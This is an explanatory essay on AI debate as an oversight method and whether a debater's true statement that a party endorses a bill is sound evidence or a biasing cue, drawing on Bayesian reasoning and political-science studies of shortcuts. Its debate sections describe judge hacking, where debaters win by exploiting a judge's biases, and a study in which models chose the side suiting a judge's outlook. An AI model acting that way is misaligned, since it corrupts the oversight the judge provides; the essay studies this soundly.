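# Party endorsements in AI debate: useful evidence or biasing cue?

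## What is a party endorsement, and what is an AI debate?

A party endorsement is a political party's stated support for, or opposition to, a particular policy. AI debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a less informed judge, usually a person, decides which is right. When the question is political, an AI system arguing for a bill can truthfully tell the judge that a certain party backs it.

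Political scientists have long disagreed about how party endorsements affect the people who hear them. Some see an endorsement as convenient and useful evidence about policies that few citizens have time to study. Others see it as a signal that people follow without thinking about the policy at all. Anyone who designs an AI debate on a political question faces the same disagreement, because the outcome depends on how the judge interprets the debaters' statements.

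### Party cues and policy information

The political scientist John Bullock uses the term "party cue" for a message that tells people which party a politician belongs to or which side a party takes on an issue. An endorsement is a party cue about an issue. Bullock's experiments set party positions against policy information, meaning facts about what a policy does, regardless of who backs it.

Suppose a bill would require hospitals to publish their prices. "The senator who wrote the bill belongs to Party A" is a party cue about affiliation. "Party A supports the bill" is an endorsement. "The bill obliges every hospital to post its prices" is policy information. Affiliation and position usually match, but a senator from Party A may write a bill that the rest of the party rejects.

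Speakers often combine the two sorts of statement. "Party A supports the bill because it will bring prices down" contains an endorsement, which is easy to check, and a prediction about prices, which hardly anyone can check. If the sentence persuades a listener, we can't tell from her reaction which part persuaded her. Researchers therefore have to separate the party cue from the policy information. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments that do this and test, among other things, whether exposure to policy information changes the influence of a party cue.

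"Endorsement" also has a wider use. Boudreau (2016), in *The Persuasion Effects of Political Endorsements*, applies it to any recommendation about which candidate or policy to support, whether from a party, an interest group, a newspaper or a celebrity. Her examples include a celebrity endorsement of a candidate, when the actor Chuck Norris urged voters to support Mike Huckabee in the 2008 presidential election, and a party endorsement of a policy, when the California Democratic Party backed a 2012 ballot proposition that included a progressive income tax increase.

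The shortcut view is that endorsements are evidence people can use with little effort. Most people have little reason to spend an evening reading a bill. But if they know roughly what a party stands for, they can learn a good deal from its position about whether they would like the bill, and they end up judging it nearly as well as if they had read it.

According to the displacement view, people who learn their party's position adopt it instead of judging the policy itself, so party leaders in effect make the decision for them.

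Both views predict that supporters of Party A will become more favorable to the hospital bill when they hear that Party A backs it, so a shift in opinion is not enough on its own to decide between them.

### How an AI debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI. A common way to teach an AI system what people want is to have people rate its behaviour and to reward whatever they rate highly. They proposed debate because this approach has a weakness. People who can't do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one well, but they can't properly rate an answer whose flaws are too subtle for them to notice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a more current example, in which an AI agent carries out an entire research project in the quantitative social sciences and even an expert would find its full output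 very difficult to judge. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

Debate brings in a second AI system of equal ability to look for the flaws. The 2018 procedure has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

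In this original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Later experiments usually assign them opposing answers, so the debaters always disagree, and if one answer is wrong, one debater has to defend it.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the turns of a debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska, the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge has heard only a few of the possible arguments about the two places. But each debater had every incentive to raise its strongest point, so the end of the argument is evidence that the points nobody raised were weaker.

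The 2018 proposal also puts this idea in mathematical form by replacing the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Working alone, H can settle only the questions in the class P. If an AI system supplies a supporting statement x for H to check, the answer to a question q is "yes" when ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some statement exists that H accepts. Questions of this form make up the class NP. If an opponent can then reply with any statement y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so the first debater needs a statement that survives every possible reply. If the number of rounds grows polynomially with the length of the question and both sides play optimally, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of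 memory. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy, and one reason for caution is that the theorem allows a suitable judge to be chosen for each problem, which can't be done with human reasoning.

In their one small experiment, two AI players saw a picture of a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. One player claimed the correct digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, which they could choose but not misreport. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. The honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a particular false digit in advance.

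Current language models debate in ordinary prose. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two debaters, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, dispute claims about COVID-19. One argued that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and both could cite reference sources. In each of three rounds, both debaters spoke, and then the judge could question either one. Judges recorded a verdict and a confidence level from 0 to 100 before and after the debate. The experimenters also ran a comparison condition called consultancy, in which a single AI system argued one side to the judge. The consultant had the correct side about half the time. This comparison helps experimenters test whether a gain in accuracy depends on hearing two opposing sides or would come just as well from a conversation with one articulate system.

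Small choices in a debate's procedure can affect the outcome. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that an AI judge significantly favoured whichever debater spoke second in each round. Many experiments avoid this by having both debaters write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds.

The reward in step five makes debate a training method. A developer would run many debates, adjusting the systems each time so that they win more often. Once training ends, users need only the opening answer, not a debate. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges that the winner is the agent "who said the most useful true thing", but the reward depends only on the judge's verdict. The method therefore relies on the claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable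 Oversight*, point out that the incentive to persuade a judge may not always align with honesty. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's biases.

How well debate works in practice remains unsettled. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested it with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and designed the study so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weaker AI models acting as judges gained nothing comparable in most settings and sometimes lost accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and was instructed to argue but not trained to win, so these results provide little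 evidence of how a system would behave after thousands of rewarded debates.

### Why political questions are a special case

All these accuracy figures depend on an answer key. The experimenters knew which digit the picture showed, or which claim was correct, so they could count how often the judge got it right. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) uses the term debate error for the gap between the outcome of a debate and the true answer, which nobody can measure without knowing that answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay urging experiments on human judges, describes the difficulty this creates. Debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, because a developer who had such a source would train on it directly, but testing debate requires one.

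Some questions about the hospital bill have answers. One can find out whether it covers private clinics by reading it. Whether prices would fall is an empirical question, though economists might need years of data to settle it. Whether the legislature should pass the bill also depends on how one weighs patients' savings against the cost to hospitals, and two well-informed people can weigh these differently. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects some disagreements to persist even among people with unlimited knowledge and time to reflect. The essay therefore defines the right answer separately for each judge, as roughly what she would conclude after learning everything relevant, thinking for as long as she liked and having help to avoid her biases. By that standard, a supporter of Party A and a supporter of Party B could both judge well and reach opposite verdicts, and an experimenter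 could not look up either one.

In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues had AI models debate moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They could not compute the judge's accuracy, so they counted how often each debater won. They also described to the debaters a judge whose outlook clashed with the debaters' own measured views, then let them pick a side. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge.

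A judge's outlook matters more when the judge belongs to a party. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one agrees with its conclusion, and asked whether a debater could ever persuade a judge to give up a false belief held from the start. Partisanship adds loyalty to a group. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists in-group bias among the reasons not to trust people's direct answers, and describes debate as able to either weaken or strengthen a bias. A judge who corrects for a bias once a debater exposes it may end up less biased, but if the judge welcomes anything that reinforces the bias, the debaters learn to make arguments that appeal to it.

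Some biases can be measured even when nobody knows which decisions were correct. The same essay discusses a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers around 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned White or African American sounding names. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a callback, but most people agree that the name should make no difference, so any effect of the name counts as a mistake. Endorsements are harder to test because a party's support for a bill may well provide information about the bill. If a judge's verdict changes after learning of the endorsement, the change could reflect bias or a sensible use of evidence.

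Suppose two AI systems debate whether the legislature should pass a hospital price bill that Party A backs and Party B opposes. The judge has not read the bill, knows little about how hospitals set prices, and leans towards Party A. The debater arguing for the bill says, among other things, "Party A supports this bill." The claim is true and easy to check, so the other debater cannot refute it. If the judge then rules for the bill, has the endorsement brought her closer to the verdict she would have reached by studying the bill, or has it swayed her without giving her a good reason?

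## When is a party endorsement good evidence?

Whether the endorsement should change the judge's view depends on which bills Party A tends to back. If the party is more likely to back a bill she would favour than one she would not, its support for the hospital bill is some evidence that she would favour it. Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising probabilities in light of evidence, determines how much her belief should change.

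### Bayes' rule and the hospital bill

Let S be the claim that the bill serves the judge's values, meaning that she would support it after studying it fully. Let E be the evidence, which is Party A's endorsement. In its odds form the rule is:

P(S | E) / P(not S | E) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | not S)]

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and 75% means odds of 3. The left side of the equation is the judge's odds after she hears of the endorsement. The right side is her odds beforehand (her "prior") multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the endorsement if the bill serves her values divided by its probability if the bill does not.

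Bullock (2007), in *Bayesian Updating of Political Beliefs*, shows why anyone who reasons about politics should follow Bayes' rule. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and the fact that "S and E" is as probable as "E and S". Nobody consciously rejects either premise, but a person who revises her beliefs in some other way implicitly rejects at least one.

Suppose the judge initially thinks a bill is 50% likely to serve her values, and that Party A endorses 80% of the bills that do and 30% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 80/30, or about 2.67, so an endorsement raises her odds from 1 to 2.67, which is a probability of about 73%. Equivalently, out of 200 bills, 100 of each kind, Party A endorses 80 that serve her values and 30 that do not, so 80 of the 110 endorsed bills, or 73%, serve her values.

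If Party A's support counts in favour of a bill, a refusal has to count against the bill. Party A declines to back 20% of the bills that serve the judge's values and 70% of the others, a ratio of 0.29, so a refusal should lower her estimate that a bill serves her values from 50% to 22%. Her starting estimate matters too. If she gave the bill only a 20% chance of serving her values, an endorsement should raise that to 40%, which still leaves her good reason to rule against it.

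The judge cannot tell whether an endorsement is good evidence just from how often the party endorses bills. If Party A backed 80% of the bills that serve her values and 80% of those that do not, the ratio would be 1 and she should stay at 50%. The ratio also differs between judges. For a supporter of Party B, Party A might endorse 30% of the bills that serve her values and 80% of those that do not. The ratio would then be 0.375, and a true statement that Party A endorsed the bill should lower her probability that it serves her values from 50% to 27%.

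In practice, the judge has to estimate the two percentages, perhaps from past bills that she came to understand. If the true figures are 60% and 45%, the ratio is only 1.33 and her confidence should be 57%. The calculation also assumes that she would have heard Party A's position whatever it was, which is not true when a debater chooses which endorsements to cite.

### Endorsements that repeat each other

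A debater can cite several endorsements that all depend on one party's position. Suppose the one arguing for the hospital bill adds that a patients' group supports it too, and that this group always follows Party A. Once the judge knows Party A's position, the group's support is certain whether or not the bill serves her values, so its likelihood ratio is 100/100, or 1, and she should stay at 73%. If she mistakes the group for an independent witness with the same record as Party A, she multiplies her odds by 2.67 a second time and moves to about 88%. Counting a second follower the same way would take her to 95%.

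Most allies fall somewhere between copying a party and judging bills independently. Suppose the group copies Party A half the time and otherwise makes up its own mind, with the same 80% and 30% record. Given that Party A has endorsed the bill, the group then endorses 90% of the bills that serve her values and 65% of those that do not. The ratio of 1.38 raises her estimate that the bill serves her values from 73% to 79%. A refusal would be much stronger evidence than an endorsement, lowering her estimate to 43%, because the group usually follows Party A.

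Even independent endorsements add less when the early ones are strong. *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart* (Boudreau, 2007) reports laboratory experiments in which 450 undergraduates earned money by solving maths problems. The problems stood in for political choices and had the advantage of known answers. Adding a second cue did not improve the students' decisions when one cue already helped them a great deal, but it did when neither cue was much use alone.

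A judge can also double count an endorsement and the facts behind it. Suppose Party A endorses the bill if a study of hospital prices is favourable and rejects it otherwise. The judge reads the study, understands it, and moves to 73%. When she then learns that Party A supports the bill, she should stay at 73%, because she could have predicted the endorsement from the study. Statisticians say that the study "screens off" the endorsement.

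A party's endorsement adds nothing to the judge's evidence only if she has seen and understood everything the party based its view on. This condition is hard to meet because the party may have staff who know how hospitals responded to earlier rules, or it may have heard from people who never spoke in public. Its endorsement would then still add something after she has read the study. It would also add something if she could not follow the study's methods.

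An endorsement reduces everything the party considered to a yes or a no, so a judge who knows only the endorsement can usually still learn a lot from policy information. A judge should therefore give an endorsement less weight as the debaters bring out the reasons behind it. If a debater cites both a price study and an endorsement based on it, the judge has only one piece of evidence.

### Evidence for which question?

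An endorsement can be strong evidence on one question and almost worthless on another. The invented figures below show how much the same sentence, "Party A supports this bill", might change a judge's estimates on four questions, each starting at 50%. They assume that Party A holds a majority in the legislature.

| Question | Party A endorses, if the answer is yes | Party A endorses, if the answer is no | Likelihood ratio | Judge moves to |
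|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the bill fit Party A's programme? | 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% |
| Will the bill pass? | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| Does the bill serve the judge's values? | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 73% |
| Will the bill lower hospital prices? | 55% | 45% | 1.22 | 55% |

The endorsement is most informative about Party A itself, since a party rarely backs bills that clash with its own programme. It is also a good guide to whether the bill will pass, because the party's members will vote on it. The judge can be less certain whether the bill serves her own values, because she must also work out how far Party A's goals match hers.

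The bill's effect on prices is even harder to infer from an endorsement. Party A may support the bill because it expects prices to fall, but it may also value openness for its own sake or want to please an ally. A party with those other motives would endorse many bills that don't lower prices. An endorsement is better evidence of an effect when the party wants that effect above all else and has the means to predict it.

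A party may also attach a forecast to its endorsement, for example that the bill will cut prices by 10%. Bullock describes the standard way to combine such a message with an existing belief when both are bell curves. The new estimate is the average of the old estimate and the message, weighted by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Suppose the judge expects no change in prices, with a variance of 4, and treats the party's forecast as a vague signal, with a variance of 36. The forecast gets a tenth of the weight, so she should now expect a fall of 1%. This method assumes the source is unbiased. If she thinks the party tends to exaggerate, she has to reduce the 10% before averaging.

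### Learning from a speaker with an interest in the outcome

So far the judge has known Party A's record, but often she knows little about a speaker except that he wants something. In their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when a listener can learn from such a speaker. Lupia (2004) sets out their model step by step in slides on the book.

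A listener has to choose between two options, here the hospital bill and the existing law. A speaker tells her that the bill is "better" or "worse" for her. She does not know which option is better for her, whether the speaker shares her interests (she gives this a probability c), or whether he has private knowledge of the matter (probability k). An informed speaker tells the truth if he shares her interests and lies if their interests conflict. An uninformed speaker says whatever he thinks will bring about the outcome he prefers.

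Lupia and McCubbins then looked for an equilibrium, where neither person could do better by changing strategy. The listener learns something in only one equilibrium, leaving aside codes in which both sides understand "better" to mean "worse". In that equilibrium she believes the speaker, and it can exist only if c is above 0.5 and k is above 0.

The likelihood ratio illustrates the first condition. If the speaker certainly knows the answer, he says "better" with probability c when the bill is better for her and 1 − c when it is worse, so the ratio is c/(1 − c). It is 2.33 at c = 0.7 and 1 at c = 0.5, where she learns nothing. Below 0.5, his words would end up carrying no information, because a hostile speaker would foresee her doing the opposite of what he recommends and change his message. Possible ignorance also weakens the signal. An informed speaker with c = 0.9 gives a ratio of 9, but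 the ratio drops to about 1.7 if there is only an even chance that he knows the answer and he would recommend the bill when ignorant.

Outside forces can stand in for shared interests. The model includes three:

- a penalty that the speaker pays for a false statement
- a cost that he must pay to speak at all, which shows the listener that the outcome matters to him
- verification, a chance v that the listener receives the true answer in place of whatever the speaker said

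If the speaker is probably hostile (c = 0.2) and v is 0.7, the listener hears "better" 76% of the time when the bill is better for her and 24% of the time when it is worse. That ratio of 3.2 is higher than the ratio for an unchecked speaker who is 70% likely to be on her side.

To test the model, Lupia and McCubbins had subjects predict coin tosses for a dollar per correct guess. Another person advised "heads" or "tails". In some trials the adviser earned money when the subject guessed right, and in others when the subject guessed wrong. Hidden die rolls determined the adviser's interests and knowledge, so the experimenters could vary how likely subjects thought it was that the adviser knew the outcome and wanted them to guess right. Some trials added a penalty for lying, a cost of speaking, or verification. The results supported the model, including its prediction that the threat of verification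 can make a speaker persuasive even when the speaker and listener have no interests in common.

The experiment is a clean test of the logic, but a coin toss has a result that everyone can see once the coin lands. Subjects also had a fair idea of the odds that the adviser was on their side, whereas a judge has to guess how far a party's interests match her own. Lupia argues that a speaker will persuade a listener who perceives the speaker as knowledgeable and sharing her interests. If she lacks enough knowledge of her own, she will choose well, meaning as she would have with more information, only if those perceptions are correct.

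A survey of 1,464 people tested the idea on a political question. Interviewers told some respondents that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money to build more prisons, and told a fifth of them nothing about any host. Lupia concludes that the host's influence depended on how much respondents thought he knew and how often they thought they agreed with him, and that a shared ideology works through these two perceptions. We can't tell from the survey whether those perceptions were right. The script also puts the questions about the host after the question about prisons, so respondents who disliked his position may have rated him lower because of it.

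In Boudreau's maths experiments, an endorser's statements improved the decisions of both skilled and unskilled subjects only when the endorser's incentives were clear. She also tested two competing experts, a setup closer to AI debate, and found that competition did not necessarily make both truthful. Subjects learned from them only when she added safeguards such as penalties for lying or a chance of verification.

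Debaters in an AI debate can expose each other's false statements, which can help the judge confirm that Party A supports the bill. Verification in Lupia and McCubbins's model does more, because it tells the listener which option is better for her. A judge who has only confirmed the endorsement still has to decide whether Party A knows what the bill would do and whether it wants what she wants.

### Why a biased adviser can be worth consulting

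The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational decision maker may do better with a biased adviser than a neutral one, even when biased advice is no easier to get and she doesn't enjoy hearing it. So neutral advisers may not always be the judge's best choice.

Advice has practical value only if it could change the decision. Suppose the judge is 70% sure that the hospital bill serves her values. A neutral adviser recommends 65% of the bills that do and 35% of the bills that do not. If he recommends this one, her confidence rises to 81%, and if he doesn't, it falls to 56%. She rules for the bill either way, so his advice has no practical value to her.

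Now suppose she consults an adviser who favors this sort of bill and recommends 95% of those that serve her values and 70% of those that do not. His yes raises her confidence that the bill serves her values only from 70% to 76%. His no lowers it to 28% and reverses her verdict. With his help she would decide correctly 75.5% of the time, against 70% without it. The neutral adviser is right more often across an even mix of good and bad bills, but the biased one is more useful to her because his rare refusals are so informative. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the point to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert a leader to the harm a proposal would do.

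For the same reason, an endorsement against a party's known leaning is strong evidence. Suppose Party B, which dislikes regulating prices, had backed the hospital bill. If it endorses 20% of such bills that serve the judge's values and 2% of those that don't, the ratio is 10, and she should raise her probability that the bill serves her values from 50% to 91%. Party B's actual opposition was expected, with a ratio of 0.82, and should lower her probability only to 45%. A surprising endorsement is weaker evidence if the party might have given it in return for votes on something else. If such deals add ten percentage points to both of Party B's endorsement rates, the ratio falls from 10 to 2.5, and she should rise only to 71%.

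Newspaper endorsements of presidential candidates fit this pattern. Brown University (2011) summarises a study by Knight and Chiang, who used data on voting intentions and newspaper readership from the months before the 2000 and 2004 elections. Among the 20 largest papers in the 2000 campaign, the least credible endorsements were the New York Times's for Al Gore and the Dallas Morning News's for George W. Bush, and each had an estimated effect below 1 percent. Both papers backed the candidate their readers would have expected.

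*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's model and finds that a decision maker learns most from an adviser whose leaning matches her own. Such an adviser recommends against a project exactly when she would reject it if she knew what he knows. If he leans too far against the project, she ignores his objections, and if he leans too far in favour, he recommends it whatever he knows. A supporter of Party A who leans towards the hospital bill can therefore learn from Party A's position, mainly because Party A might have refused to support the bill.

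Other models add reasons to tolerate some disagreement. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study advisers who share the decision maker's goals but start with different beliefs. An adviser who disagrees with her works harder to gather evidence because he hopes to change her mind, but he also discloses less of what he finds. They conclude that she should still pick an adviser with at least some difference of opinion. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, consider a leader who can consult a like-minded adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to drop the like-minded one, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser.

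### What Bayes' rule leaves open

The analysis above takes the judge's values, starting belief and likelihood ratio as given. Critics can object that this allows almost any conclusion. A committed supporter of Party A could decide that its endorsements have a likelihood ratio of 50, move from 50% to 98% confidence, and claim to have followed Bayes' rule.

Bullock accepts much of this. He points out that the rule does not specify what a person should believe at the start, which evidence she should use or how she should interpret it. Because a person can follow the rule exactly while overlooking or misreading most of the facts, he calls it inadequate as a standard of rational political thinking. But he argues that it should be part of any such standard, and that researchers should combine it with restrictions on how people interpret evidence.

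The likelihood ratio for an endorsement is a claim about how often the party backs bills that serve the judge's values compared with bills that do not, so the judge can check it against the party's record. A supporter who puts the ratio at 50 is claiming that Party A is at least 50 times as likely to back a bill that serves her values as one that does not, and a few bills the party backed that she came to regret may be enough to refute this. She must also treat the party's refusal to endorse a bill as evidence against it, and she should not count an ally's endorsement as further evidence if the ally only copies the party.

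Starting beliefs are harder to hold to a standard. Two judges who begin at 10% and 90%, and who agree that the ratio is 2.67, should end at 23% and 96%. They have learned the same thing from the endorsement and still disagree about the bill. The rule could not correct a judge's values, since the question is whether the bill serves those values, whatever they are.

This makes bias hard for an observer to detect. Bullock argues that people who follow Bayes' rule need not come to agree as they learn, and that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias. In the hospital example, the Party A supporter and the Party B supporter both started at 50% and heard the same sentence, but one should move to 73% and the other to 27%. An experimenter who saw only that they had moved apart could not tell whether either had made a mistake.

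## Do people judge better when they know which party backs a bill?

If researchers can't tell bias from sound reasoning by a shift in opinion, they need another standard for good judgment. Those who study political shortcuts have compared people's choices with the votes of better-informed people, each voter's own stated preferences, and facts an experimenter can look up. The view that these shortcuts help people judge well holds up by some of these standards but not others.

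### The argument for shortcuts

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs reasoned that learning about politics takes a voter time and effort, while her single vote has almost no chance of changing the result. It therefore makes sense for her to stay ignorant of most policy detail, and a party label saves her the work of looking up each candidate's positions.

Samuel Popkin, a political scientist, argued in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991) that people pick up much of what they need to know from daily life, for instance by paying a mortgage or insuring a car, and can fill the gaps with easily obtained signals such as party labels. If Downs and Popkin are both right, it seems to follow that a voter with the right signals will choose as she would if she were informed. According to a Newswise (1998) report on their book, Lupia and McCubbins similarly held that a reasoned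 choice requires the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions, which is less than full information.

Few people dispute that voters lack information. *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (Lau and Redlawsk, 2001) reviews research showing that barely half of Americans can name even the most prominent cabinet members. Heuristics are rules of thumb that save mental effort, such as voting by party label.

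The dispute is over whether rules of thumb make up for citizens' missing knowledge. In 2000, the political scientists James Kuklinski and Paul Quirk complained that advocates of the shortcut view had not shown this. Doing so would require evidence that most citizens routinely use particular rules of thumb in particular situations, and that using them leads to good or at least reasonable decisions.

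### California's five insurance measures

The best-known evidence for the shortcut view comes from November 1988, when Californians voted on five rival measures on car insurance and related legal fees. Trial lawyers sponsored one, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader another, and the insurance industry two more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*. The industry spent more than $65 million on the campaign, compared with about $15 million by the trial lawyers and $2 million by consumer activists. It passed some of its money through organisations that looked like consumer groups. Neither major party backed any of the measures, so the useful cue was the insurance industry's position.

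Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters on what five measures would do and where the insurance industry stood on them. In four questions, he asked which measures would bring in no-fault insurance, give discounts to good drivers, limit lawyers' fees, or ban redlining, the practice of penalising drivers for where they live. Voters could score one point per measure on each question, and Lupia counted anyone with at least 10 of the 20 possible points as knowledgeable. He then compared three groups: knowledgeable voters who knew the industry's position, less knowledgeable voters who knew it, and less knowledgeable voters who did not.

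The table shows how many percentage points each less knowledgeable group's vote differed from that of the knowledgeable voters who also knew the industry's position. The last two columns come from a 2019 reanalysis of the same data with stricter scoring.

| Measure | Knew industry's position | Did not know it | Knew it (stricter scoring) | Did not know it (stricter scoring) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
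| Proposition 100 (trial lawyers) | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 (a legislator and an insurance executive) | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 (Nader) | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 (insurance industry) | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 (insurance industry) | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

On the original scoring, less knowledgeable voters who knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like the best-informed group. But that scoring gave voters a point for every wrong option they left unticked, even if they had no idea it was wrong. In a simulation that excluded the most absurd combinations of answers, about 56% of people guessing at random would have passed as knowledgeable. The reanalysis gave a point for each correct tick and took one away for each wrong tick, which cut that share to about 5%. The voting gaps between the two groups who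 knew the industry's position then grew, but stayed well below the gaps for less knowledgeable voters who did not know it. With an even higher bar for knowledge, the pattern became less regular.

Lupia also observed who knew the industry's position rather than assigning that knowledge at random, so people who knew it may have been more interested in the campaign or more suspicious of insurers to begin with. In the reanalysis, even among knowledgeable voters, those who knew where the industry stood differed from those who didn't by 22 points on Proposition 100 and 29 points on Proposition 106. Voters who knew the industry's position may have learned something from it that they could not learn from the provisions, or they may simply have been a different kind of voter.

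Differences this large matter in a close vote. Only Nader's measure passed, with 51.1% of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Election Returns*. Lupia's earlier doctoral work, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), combined a mathematical model with the insurance survey and laboratory experiments. He concluded that voters don't need full information to vote as they would if they had it. But without certain kinds of information, he found, rational voters can choose the option whose outcome they like least, so wealthy interests can manipulate the result.

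### Voting like the informed and voting well

Using knowledgeable voters as the standard assumes that they choose well. McCubbins later checked this assumption with Burnett and Garrett in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*. They asked 1,002 voters leaving polling places in San Diego in November 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to produce half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025.

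Early in the interview, voters said whether they favoured a large increase in renewable power even if it raised electricity rates. About eight minutes later they reported how they had voted on the measure. The interviewers also asked what share of power the measure required, whether it limited increases in bills, and which side the gas and electric companies had taken. The companies had opposed it, and the campaign against it spent almost $30 million.

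As in the insurance study, voters who knew the companies' position voted much like voters who knew the facts. But neither group matched their votes to their own stated preferences any better than voters who knew nothing about the measure. Of all voters, 26.4% voted against their preference. This was more common among those who favoured renewable power, 35.7% of whom voted no, than among those who did not, 12.5% of whom voted yes. Burnett and colleagues suspect that many voters reject a complicated measure as a precaution.

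As the researchers acknowledge, a supporter of renewable power might have had good reasons to reject this particular measure, so some of the 35.7% may not have made a mistake. Only 2.4% of people answered all three knowledge questions correctly, so the study can't show that thorough knowledge is useless. It does show that a cue can make people vote like better-informed voters without bringing their votes any closer to what they say they want.

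### Experts, novices and unusual politicians

Lau and Redlawsk also judged choices by each voter's own values, but in a laboratory, where they could watch people gather information. Across four experiments, 657 adults took part in mock presidential campaigns with invented candidates. Headings such as a candidate's name and "stand on defense spending" scrolled down a computer screen, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read before they disappeared. The campaigns deliberately offered more information than anyone could read.

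The researchers inferred which heuristics each person used from what information she opened, how early and how often. To judge whether she voted correctly, they scored each candidate from −1 to +1, according to her own political views, on every kind of information she had looked up for at least two candidates, and averaged the scores. A vote for the candidate with the highest average counted as correct.

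In the primary elections, heavy use of party, ideology and endorsements raised the probability of a correct vote by about 20 percentage points among politically sophisticated participants and lowered it by almost 21 points among unsophisticated ones. This result mostly concerns ideology and endorsements from interest groups, because candidates in a party's primary share the same party label.

Party labels became useful in the general election, when each participant chose between her own party's candidate and the other party's. The other party's candidate was a conventional moderate for some participants, while for others he held a mix of very liberal, very conservative and moderate positions that were about as moderate on average. Relying heavily on party labels raised sophisticated participants' chance of voting correctly from 55% to 81% when the opponent was conventional, and lowered it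 from 77% to 58% when he held the mixed positions.

Taken at face value, these figures imply that the heuristic raises a sophisticated voter's chance of voting correctly by 26 percentage points when the opponent is typical of his party and lowers it by 19 when he is not. She therefore gains from it as long as more than about 42% of opponents are typical. If 90% are typical, she votes correctly about 79% of the time with heavy use of the heuristic and 57% with light use.

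These numbers are less reliable than they look. The general-election analysis had only 178 participants, and the researchers did not assign anyone to rely on heuristics, so people who sought out party labels may have differed in other ways. The standard for a correct vote also counted group endorsements and party among the things a voter might care about. This gives some credit for following them, so it is striking that novices still did worse.

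*Heuristics Behaving Badly* (Dancey and Sheagley, 2013) found the same kind of drawback outside the laboratory. It used a large 2006 survey to compare what citizens believed about their senators' votes on seven prominent roll calls with how the senators had actually voted. Politically interested citizens knew the most when a senator voted with the party, but were the most misinformed when a senator broke with it. They had learned what each party usually does and inferred the senator's vote from that, while people who paid little attention had less knowledge to infer from.

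### Reading the endorser wrongly

All of these uses of a cue require people to know what the endorser stands for. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2024), in *Heuristic Projection*, tested this with interest groups that rate members of Congress. If Americans for Prosperity, an economically conservative group, gives a representative a perfect score, a voter who favours redistribution should approve of him less. But voters in the study often assumed the group shared their own views, inferred that the representative did too, and approved of him more.

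Mistaking an opposing party for an ally is worse than ignoring its endorsement. In the hospital example, a supporter of Party B who made this mistake about Party A would move from 50% to 73%, when she should move to 27%. Politicians benefit from a related habit. In experiments in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, Kevins (2022) found in *Projection in the Face of Centrism* that voters from across the political spectrum tended to assume that a self-declared centrist belonged to their own party.

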